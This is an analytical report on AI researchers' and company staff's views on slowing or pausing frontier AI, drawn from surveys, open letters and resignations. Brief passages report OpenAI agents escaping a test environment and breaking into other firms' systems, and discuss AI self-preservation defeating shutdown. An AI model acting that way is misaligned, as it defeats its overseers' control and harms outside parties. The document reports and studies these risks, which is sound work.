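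"Malicious use" has a similar problem. Karanam points out that few respondents described what kind of misuse they had in mind. One person might have meant fake videos and another a biological weapon, and a government would need very different rules for each.

Nearly a quarter of the answers were about malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a model has left the laboratory. Karanam notes that this fits with calls from technology optimists to regulate the use of AI and not its development. Yann LeCun made a similar argument against the pause proposed in 2023. But people who worry about use don't necessarily favor that policy. A researcher who fears that criminals will use a powerful model might want to restrict access to it, or might think it safer if nobody trains it.

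Only 1.6% of respondents, about 60 people, mentioned speed, and about 37 of them worried that progress would slow or stall. Yet 40% of the whole sample had disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible. For most of those people, the pace of AI was evidently not their biggest concern, and they may not have thought much about it until they took the survey. Such opinions may change quickly and depend heavily on how a question is worded.

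Field wanted to know why researchers disagreed about catastrophe. Respondents rated nine statements, based on objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). None of the statements was about regulation. For five of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average score in each group.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
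|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

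At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. The two opinions are compatible if a risk is real but other people exaggerate it. The last row is the closest to a question about slowing down for safety, and few people in any group objected to safety work. Industry respondents objected least, although they were the most likely to think the risks were overstated.

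Field describes two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a tool that its users can control, prefer to build AGI sooner, and think they could simply switch off a system that misbehaved. People in the second expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The two clusters differ most clearly on the statement about switching off AI, which respondents who wanted AGI soon rated 3.4 on average and those who never wanted it built rated 1.8.

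The debate about a halt depends in large part on whether people could always turn off a dangerous AI system. If they could, it makes sense to build the system, watch it and turn it off when something goes wrong. But if a capable enough system could stop them from turning it off, they would have to halt before building it. Researchers who disagree on this question could agree about every other risk of AI and still disagree about whether to pause.

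The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract puts the share who had heard of the term at only 21%, which contradicts the paper's own table.) Field concludes that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining such concepts.

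Explaining the concepts might not change many minds, though. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so their concern may lead to knowledge as well as result from it. A sceptic could add that learning a field's vocabulary doesn't make its predictions true. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine learning than the others did.

The sample is too small to settle the question. The safety researchers' average scores are consistent with a group of only seven people, most of them from one fellowship programme that selects people concerned about AI risk. Their scores differ so much from everyone else's that chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but a few unusual answers could easily explain the difference between academics and people in industry.

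### Comparing the four surveys

All four samples consisted largely or partly of people who publish papers or speak at conferences. Staff of frontier companies can only have made up a small part of each sample, and even the industry respondents would include many people at firms that have never trained a large model.

The surveys also took place when AI was much less capable than it is now. The UCL survey closed before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Someone who thought in July 2024 that AGI was too distant to justify a halt had weaker evidence than researchers had in 2026.

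| Survey | When it took place | Population | Respondents | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, on a halt | Between summer 2024 and March 2025 | AAAI community | 475 in all, but probably fewer on this question | Halt AGI research until there is a way to fully control such systems (paraphrase) | About 70% opposed |
| AAAI, on regulation | Same | Same | About 160 on this question | Key strategies for AI safety and ethics, with several choices allowed (paraphrase) | 61% chose regulation |
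| McClain and colleagues | August to October 2024 | US authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences | 1,013 | The US government will "go too far" or "not go far enough" regulating AI's use | 28% too far, 56% not far enough |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, worldwide | 4,260 | "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" | 29% agreed, about 40% disagreed |
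| Field | By February 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, with some doctoral students and safety researchers | 111 | When "we should build AGI", from never to as fast as possible | Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", and other groups were divided |

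## What AI company staff have asked for, 2024 to 2026

Most evidence of what frontier company staff think comes from open letters, interviews and public resignations. In September 2024, about 120 current and former employees backed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models, although several of their employers opposed it. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees and some of their bosses asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down but, like the 2024 group, did not ask for a pause.

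### The staff letter for California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to expensive adaptations of those models (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

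| When | What the developer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol (with secrets removed) |
| Before release, or any use beyond training and testing | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable |
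| Every year | Hire an outside auditor (from 2026) and send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance |
| After a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general within 72 hours |

The attorney general could have sued a company that broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. Companies would not have needed a licence or had to wait for an official to approve a model.

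The bill would have required companies to plan for a pause without imposing one. Developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping a training run, and a safety protocol describing when they would do so. This comes close to a conditional pause written into law, except that each company would have chosen its own trigger.

Legislators had been paying attention to company staff for some months. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its official analysis, *SB 1047*, by quoting an earlier letter in which current and former employees warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction.

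On 9 September, before Governor Gavin Newsom had decided whether to sign the bill, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and add reasonable safeguards. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI.

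Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 signatories of the letter, 37 of them at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The letter is most informative about these 37, who publicly contradicted their employers while the employers were lobbying against the bill. Many of the other signatories risked less, because they had already left their companies or worked for one that wasn't opposing the bill. Still, the 37 are a very small share of the three companies' staff.

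OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation. Meta, Microsoft and Google also wrote to lawmakers to oppose it. The Markup (2024) reported that industry opponents considered it a threat to start-ups and open-source software. Anthropic, which had asked for changes to an earlier draft, told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The bill would have banned companies from punishing employees who told the state about a dangerous model, even if the company had broken no law. The opposing companies said little about this provision, which mattered directly to their staff. Some signatories may have wanted this protection more than the rules on testing, but the letter doesn't show how much weight they gave to each.

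Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he accepted a responsibility to regulate the industry but objected to using a model's cost and the amount of computation behind it to decide whether to regulate it.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues held 40- to 60-minute interviews about the risks of automating AI research and how to respond to them.

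The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 (14%) agreed to take part. Seven had written papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight had been involved in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. The team asked for recommendations of people who might disagree, which should have brought in some sceptics. But most interviewees already had a professional interest in the subject, and some of the contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers.

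Only seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company at the time, and another four had worked at one before. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The other five worked at nonprofits, a start-up or large technology companies that the team didn't count as frontier developers.

Twenty interviewees named automated AI research as one of the gravest risks, though most of them did not see it as a separate danger. In 18 interviews, people said it would make every other risk from AI worse, and in 17 they worried that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control. People can hold these worries without expecting AI's abilities to grow explosively. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as a shortage of computing power or data.

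Company and academic researchers differed in how much they had thought about the question. All the researchers from frontier companies said their colleagues regularly discussed it, and some added that their managers encouraged this. One academic said that raising it at a university meant "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics had watched AI fall short of what was promised for decades, and worked in a culture that rewards criticism.

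Company researchers may be more worried than outsiders because they have seen progress that outsiders haven't. Or companies may attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and then give them commercial reasons to exaggerate it. Policymakers should give staff opinion extra weight in the first case and less in the second. Former employees could help show which explanation is right, since they have seen the work but no longer depend on the salary. The four in this study had mixed views on whether there was a clear path to automating AI research, but four people are too few to settle the matter.

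The team also asked about *red lines*, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments, such as a conditional pause, if an AI system crosses them. The interviewees were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems.

The limit is hard to define. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes what people fear but is hard to measure. A score on a particular test is easier to measure, though it may have little to do with the danger. Checking that companies comply is also a problem, which a researcher at a frontier company called "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would require unacceptable surveillance. Timing is difficult too, because a limit could block useful work if it comes too early and would be useless if it comes too late. A former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy",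 because a crude rule is at least hard to argue with.

Sceptics of red lines often preferred transparency. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research and to let outsiders see how they used AI internally. These rules would be binding but light, since a report alone could not stop a model. The strength of support is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, "almost all" interviewees favoured transparency, but the main text counts only five who clearly preferred it to fixed limits. Both can be true if many interviewees liked transparency but didn't see it as a substitute for red lines.

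Rules on internal use could matter a great deal. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear expectation, half thought companies would keep models that could do AI research to themselves. If they are right, a law that applied only when a company released a model would not cover the models that most worried these researchers. SB 1047 probably would have covered them, because it would have required companies to test a model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluating that model.

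### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

Ten months after the interviews, on 28 July 2026, company staff published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It repeats the worry that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The staff wrote that companies, governments and society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and no tools exist to slow everyone down together.

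The signatories' one-sentence request is quite narrow. They want the US government to "support an international effort", but don't ask it to act alone or write a law. The effort would develop "technical and governance tools", which the statement doesn't list. A technical tool might be a way to check from outside whether a data centre is doing a large training run, and a governance tool might be an agreement on who can order a slowdown. The tools would be for pacing "automated AI development", so the statement doesn't clearly cover ordinary research by people.

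Many of the signatories may not want to use such tools yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and thought that they "don't want a pause". Wildeford said they wanted to be able to slow down later with the support of a third party. His account is second-hand, and at least a few signatories wanted more than that.

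The comments that signatories left on the website show more clearly how much they differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the automation of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted everyone to coordinate and slow down. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities, was shocked by the recent pace and wanted "much, much better coordination". Dawn Song of Meta was concerned about AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in software. Edward Hughes of the start-up Inherent wanted time to understand how AI would change society as a whole. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, thought it important that the United States support the effort, for the sake of "the liberties of the free world".

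These people would probably disagree about when to use the tools. Gao might use them as soon as they were ready. Someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks might be satisfied once companies had improved their defences, while someone who wants society to adapt could need many years. John Schulman signed partly for another reason, to establish *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about a concern and knows that everyone else knows. The 2022 survey of language researchers showed that people in AI can badly misjudge their colleagues' opinions, so a public list of names can be useful even if it changes nobody's mind.

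Only 76 of the 1,171 signatories then listed (about 6%) had left a comment. Those who did probably felt more strongly than the rest, and the site shows only a few of their comments in full.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company helped to shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This may explain the statement's caution. Staff who backed SB 1047 supported specific legal duties that several of their employers were trying to defeat, whereas those who signed the 2026 statement made a request that leading companies found acceptable and that would not have obliged those companies to do anything.

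### How many signed, and what silence can't show

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the evening of publication. The total passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by 9 September. More than four-fifths of the signatories had therefore signed by the end of the first day, and six weeks of publicity added fairly few.

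The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. The website doesn't give totals by company, but it displays 20 prominent names. Eight of them work at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines. They include five co-founders of Anthropic, among them Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. None of the 20 works at xAI or a Chinese company. The organizers chose whom to display, so the list is not a random sample of the signatories, but it shows that some of the most senior people at several companies signed.

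The share of staff who signed can only be estimated roughly, because the companies don't publish how many people work on frontier AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, and Meta about 74,000. The 1,300 signatures equal 0.5% of those two workforces combined, but most of those employees have nothing to do with frontier AI. If, for illustration, 10,000 people across all the companies worked on it, 13% signed, and if 20,000 did, 6.5% signed. The signatories would be a majority only if all the companies combined had fewer than 2,600 frontier AI workers. That is implausibly low, so most of the people who could have signed almost certainly didn't.

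Employees who did not sign were not necessarily opponents. Some may have wanted an immediate slowdown and thought the statement too weak to be worth signing. Others may have supported an international effort but not trusted the US government with it, since many machine learning researchers distrusted that government in 2019. Fear of the employer was probably a weaker reason for silence than in 2024, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. But his signature could also have encouraged junior staff to sign for the sake of their careers. Only a confidential survey of company staff could measure how these pressures affected the total.

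On 21 July, a week before publication, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan reported widespread alarm inside the companies, and this may have persuaded some people to sign. Others had been worried for much longer, as the 2025 interviews show. We can't tell how much difference the incident made without the date of each signature.

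### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

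According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but expected a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify going ahead.

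He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Giving up those shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. It is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Coxon's appeal to other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which Coxon did not specify. Fortune (2026) published a journalist's complaint that the post was vague, offered no proof and named no project that anyone could shut down. That criticism is fair if the post is read as a policy proposal. Coxon's resignation shows that he no longer wants to do the work, but it could be consistent with support for a halt, a slowdown, or strict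 rules on all companies.

Two of his colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of the chance of human extinction appeared at the start, wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what its developers intend) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on overseeing AI systems, wrote that developers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is one person's impression of his colleagues and would be worth testing in a survey.

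Hubinger and Coxon both thought AI might kill everyone, but they did not entirely agree about Anthropic. Hubinger believed that the company was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was not acting responsibly. Hubinger stayed after Coxon left. A researcher may stay because they believe that a worse team would otherwise do the same work, or that safety research is most useful where people are building the most capable models. Coxon seems to have decided that such reasons keep everyone racing to build more capable AI.

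No prominent Anthropic employee seems to have publicly argued that Coxon was exaggerating the danger, but his colleagues may not all have agreed with him. Someone who thought the risk negligible had little to gain from contradicting a departing colleague in front of millions of people. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk much lower than Hubinger does, some of them close to zero.

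In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts the resignation among at least five notable departures or group statements about AI safety since 2023. Later in September, the nonprofit Palisade Research released videos in which current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers described their fears. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Some participants also said that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Palisade sought researchers who wanted to warn the public, so the videos don't show how common these views are.

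Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies and now helps run an AI nonprofit, used the project to challenge the main assumption of *Pacing the Frontier*. He thought companies were exaggerating how much coordination was the problem, and that a company doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

Staff opinion on a slowdown depends heavily on whether Irving is right that a leading company could slow down alone. If one company's restraint would simply hand the lead to a less careful rival, it makes sense to build international tools first and slow down later. If a leading company could slow down without that happening, waiting for the tools is an excuse. OpenAI gave Irving's view some support that summer when it paused parts of its frontier development on its own after the security incident, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But OpenAI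 began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, so its pause shows that a company can survive a break of a few weeks but doesn't establish that it could survive a year-long one.

The incident also tested conditional pauses, because OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its own safety policy. Several outside experts thought that the incident might have met this condition, and OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept such a pledge when the company itself judges whether the condition has been met. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, went further than the company's pledge two days before Coxon resigned, writing that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

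### A pledge to stop if enough others do

Coxon stopped alone, and Anthropic could replace him. A proposal that circulated online in 2026 would let researchers stop together. Each would pledge to stop working on advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months, and the pledges would take effect only once an agreed number of researchers at the leading companies had made them.

Economists call this an *assurance contract*. Many crowdfunding sites use one, charging people only if enough of them pledge. It suits people who are willing to stop with others but see no point in stopping alone. If the threshold is 1,000 and only 400 researchers sign, none of them has to act, so none risks a job for a gesture that would have failed.

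A website would show the number of pledges at each company, with the companies' names hidden. "Stopping" could mean taking leave, walking out, or coming to work as usual but doing only safety research. The aim would be to slow the race for a while and press governments to act. Biologists have similarly agreed not to create *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, because it might be catastrophic. But no industry was making money from mirror life, and no large companies were competing to build it first.

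The number of pledges would matter less than how they were spread across companies. If nearly all the people who stopped worked at one company, its rivals would gain, which is what many staff fear from a unilateral pause. The proposal covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A sensible threshold would probably require a minimum number of pledges at each, which would make it much harder to reach. Chinese researchers could draw their government's attention as well as lose their jobs. If the organizers left out the Chinese companies, some Western researchers might refuse to join.

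The organizers would also have to check that the people pledging worked at these companies, while most of those people would want to hide their names from their employers. Even an email sent to a work address could expose them. Employers could also fire people for walking out, and a researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

The most worried researchers would be the most likely to sign the pledge, so a stoppage could leave less worried colleagues to build the next model. Researchers' bargaining power may also be shrinking as AI takes over more of their work. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. A walkout would still do damage if companies depend on a few people's judgement about which experiments to run, but it would do less if computing power matters more than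 staff.

Nobody knows how many researchers would sign. The proposal's first step is a confidential survey to find out what terms, if any, they would accept. It lists questions for people in the field but reports no results. The closest figure is the 31% of machine learning researchers who said in 2019 that they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons, but that is weak evidence of how many would stop doing their own jobs.

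The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* don't show whether researchers would stop work, because signing carried little risk and committed nobody to stopping. A pledge to stop if enough others signed would be a better measure, especially as the count neared the threshold and signing began to carry a real risk. A low count would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that researchers didn't want to stop or that they did but doubted a walkout would work.

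## The autumn 2026 survey of researchers, and whether opinion has moved

Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers who answered a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The survey appears to be the first of AI researchers to produce such a majority. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress, and about 70% of AAAI's respondents later opposed a halt to AGI research. Researchers have probably become more willing to slow AI development since then, but the surveys are too different to show how many have changed their minds.

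### One result from the November survey

Sandle's summary gives only one result, and the original study doesn't seem easy to find. The study's organizer, sampling frame, response rate, dates and exact question wording are therefore unclear, as are any answers about regulation.

"More than half" could mean 51% or 70%. If the share is close to 51%, the sample size matters a lot. If 100 randomly chosen researchers answered and 52 favoured slowing or stopping, the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. With 2,000 answers and the same share in favour, the range would be about 50% to 54%.

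The split between slowing and stopping matters more for policy. A total of 55%, for example, could be 50% who want to slow down and 5% who want to stop, or 20% and 35%. A treaty banning frontier training would have very little support in the first case and quite a lot in the second.

Unease about the pace of AI already extended beyond safety campaigners in 2023. That year AI Impacts surveyed people it had found through ordinary machine learning conferences and a journal, and 224 of the 646 who chose a speed wanted slower progress. Sandle's article nevertheless presents the autumn 2026 survey as a sign that this unease "is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

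It would also help to know when the researchers answered, because survey results can take a long time to publish. UCL's paper on what worries AI researchers came out in 2026, for example, but its respondents had answered in summer 2024. If the November survey's respondents answered before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, that incident can't explain the majority.

### Other surveys from 2026

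There seems to be no other 2026 survey of a broad sample of AI researchers on whether development should slow down. AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published newer results from its question about pace. A few other surveys of "experts" look relevant, but their respondents or questions were different.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same kinds of people about AI. In spring 2026 it asked experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) how soon AI would manage long software tasks. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. When the survey opened on 20 April,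 the best models reached that success rate only on tasks of about an hour and a half.

These answers are predictions, so they don't show what the panelists wanted. Someone who expects AI to do a day's programming by 2028 might welcome that or want to prevent it. The panel is more useful as an example of how to measure change, because its organizers can compare new answers with old ones.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed national security professionals, from former under secretaries in the US government to retired generals and admirals. The survey is closer to the policy question than to AI research. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of them thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Like "slowing or stopping", "at or above" combines two positions.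 Someone who thinks the risk is exactly at the limit might want to carry on carefully, while someone who thinks it is far above the limit has a reason to stop. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, supported the survey.

In early 2026, the organizers of an event about existential risk surveyed AI safety leaders who attended. One critic objected that the guests mostly shared an outlook common in effective altruism, especially at two offices where many of its AI specialists have worked, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. An organizer replied that this was fair, given the event's topic.

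As another commenter noted, the reply misses part of the objection. Many people worry about existential risk without sharing that outlook, including those around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group PauseAI, which both want AI development to stop. If the organizers invited few of them, the survey could have understated support for a halt among people who worry about extinction, even though it would have overstated concern about extinction among AI researchers in general.

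The same survey had two further problems. Some people answered after reading the event's agenda and recommended memos, several of which emphasized the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power, though the organizers doubted that this had much influence. When the organizers asked where additional effort should go, some guests thought they had to divide a fixed total, so that any increase for one cause required a cut to another.

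### Who was asked, and who answered

The people in the November survey may have been different from those in earlier ones, so the results could differ even if no individual had changed their mind. Suppose that 35% of ordinary AI researchers want slower progress, as in 2023, and that 90% of safety researchers do. If 29% of the sample worked on safety, 51% of the whole sample would want slower progress. Nobody has measured the actual share among safety researchers, but their answers to Field's questions in 2025 suggest that they are much more cautious than other researchers.

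Smaller differences between samples may not matter. In 2023, AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal to the two conferences it had used before, and respondents from the new venues had opinions similar to the rest. All of those venues publish technical AI research, though, so adding safety researchers, staff of frontier companies, or people who study AI's effects on society could still have a large effect.

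Even with the same sampling frame, supporters of a slowdown might have been more or less willing to respond than everyone else. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post about AI Impacts' 2023 results, argued that researchers who weren't very concerned about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. AI Impacts has since published evidence against a large effect of such nonresponse on its median estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe, but that evidence doesn't apply to a different survey with a different invitation.

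A calculation shows how much nonresponse could matter. Suppose 60% of survey respondents favour slowing down (an example, not the November result). If supporters were as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would also be 60%.

Now imagine that supporters were twice as likely to answer, with response rates of 20% for supporters and 10% for everyone else. For every 100 respondents:

- 60 supporters answered, so the team must have invited 60 ÷ 0.20 = 300 supporters
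- 40 others answered, so the team must have invited 40 ÷ 0.10 = 400 others
- the true share of supporters is 300 ÷ 700, or 43%

If supporters were half as likely to answer, with a response rate of 5%, the 60 who answered would represent 60 ÷ 0.05 = 1,200 supporters. The true share of supporters would then be 1,200 ÷ 1,600, or 75%.

If *s* is the share of respondents in favour, and supporters were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else, then the share in favour among all those invited is *s* ÷ (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). The majority disappears once *k* reaches *s* ÷ (1 − *s*).

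| Share of respondents in favour | True share if supporters were twice as likely to respond | True share if supporters were half as likely to respond | Value of *k* that removes the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 34% | 68% | 1.04 |
| 55% | 38% | 71% | 1.22 |
| 60% | 43% | 75% | 1.50 |
| 70% | 54% | 82% | 2.33 |

A 51% majority among respondents could easily be due to who chose to respond. If supporters were about 4% more likely to respond than other researchers, only about half of all researchers would be supporters. With a 70% result, supporters would still be a majority even if they were twice as likely to respond.

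The overall response rate limits how wrong the result could be, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. If 80% of those invited had answered, and 60% of them were in favour, the true share would be between 48% and 68%, whatever the remaining fifth believed. With the 15% response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the true share could in theory be anywhere from 9% to 94%. Those extremes are very unlikely, because they require everyone who didn't respond to hold the same opinion.

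Response rates do vary with other characteristics by nearly as much as in the example. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, women and highly cited researchers were each about a third less likely to respond than researchers in general. We don't know whether response rates differ this much between supporters and opponents of a slowdown.

Nonresponse is a less convincing explanation for the whole change since 2023, because a constant bias would have affected both results. In 2023, 54 respondents favoured slower progress for every 100 who did not. At 51% support, the figure would be 104. If true opinion had stayed the same, supporters' willingness to respond, relative to other people's, would have had to nearly double in three years. At 60%, it would have had to nearly triple. Alarming news could have made worried people keener to answer, but either change would be big. This is some evidence that opinion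 moved, although the argument works only if the two surveys sampled similar people and asked similar questions.

### Slowing the frontier is an easier request than halting AGI research

The most striking contrast, between the November majority and AAAI's 70% against a halt, is also the least informative, because the same people could have given both answers. If 70% opposed a halt, up to 30% could have supported one. If exactly 30% did, and another 25% opposed a halt but wanted development to slow down, a survey that combined slowing and stopping would have found 55% in favour on the same day.

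The halt could also have affected research in many respondents' own university departments, whereas slowing frontier development costs a professor little.

AI Impacts' 2023 question is a better comparison, because its answers "somewhat slower" and "much slower" resemble "slowing". But that question covered all of AI, so a researcher who feared only the largest models might have chosen the current speed in 2023 and slower frontier development in 2026 without changing their mind.

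One difference works the other way. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that all projects would slow down equally, which removed the fear of losing to a rival. If the November question included no such assumption, some people who liked the idea of a slowdown may have rejected it as unworkable. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind made the same distinction at the World Economic Forum in 2026. Both favoured a slower pace but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

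That paper, from July, suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks of AI and the best ways to address each one. It predicts that such a survey would currently produce "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". The November result is consistent with that prediction, because researchers can agree that frontier development should slow down while disagreeing about which danger justifies a slowdown, how large it should be, and who should enforce it.

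### What public polls show about wording

Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026 in which several pollsters asked the US public about the pace of AI. The share who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, depending on the question. If wording can produce a 22-point gap within one country and year, it could also account for part or even most of the 16-point rise among researchers, from 35% to 51%.

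The comparison isn't exact, because wording probably doesn't account for all 22 points. Researchers may also have firmer opinions about AI than the public, which would make their answers less sensitive to wording. But only 1.6% of UCL's respondents mentioned speed when asked for their main worry, so many researchers may not have had a settled view on speed, at least in 2024.

Other public polls from the same few months offered quite different choices.

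| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | An off switch for AI | 86% wanted one |
| Data for Progress, September | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% in favour |
| CBS News, September | Slowing or stopping AI development | Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it |
| AP-NORC, October | The current speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

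In the AP-NORC poll, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked people to judge the speed of AI development, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) explain in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The 64% who thought it was too fast did not necessarily all want a law to slow it down. However, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten thought the US government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, so most people did want the government to do something.

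In 2026, 27% of the public thought the speed was "about right", the same share as the researchers who preferred the current speed in 2023. But 38% of those researchers had wanted faster progress, whereas only 8% of the public thought progress was too slow. Researchers may well have moved closer to the public since 2023, but no one has asked both groups the same question in a 2026 survey.

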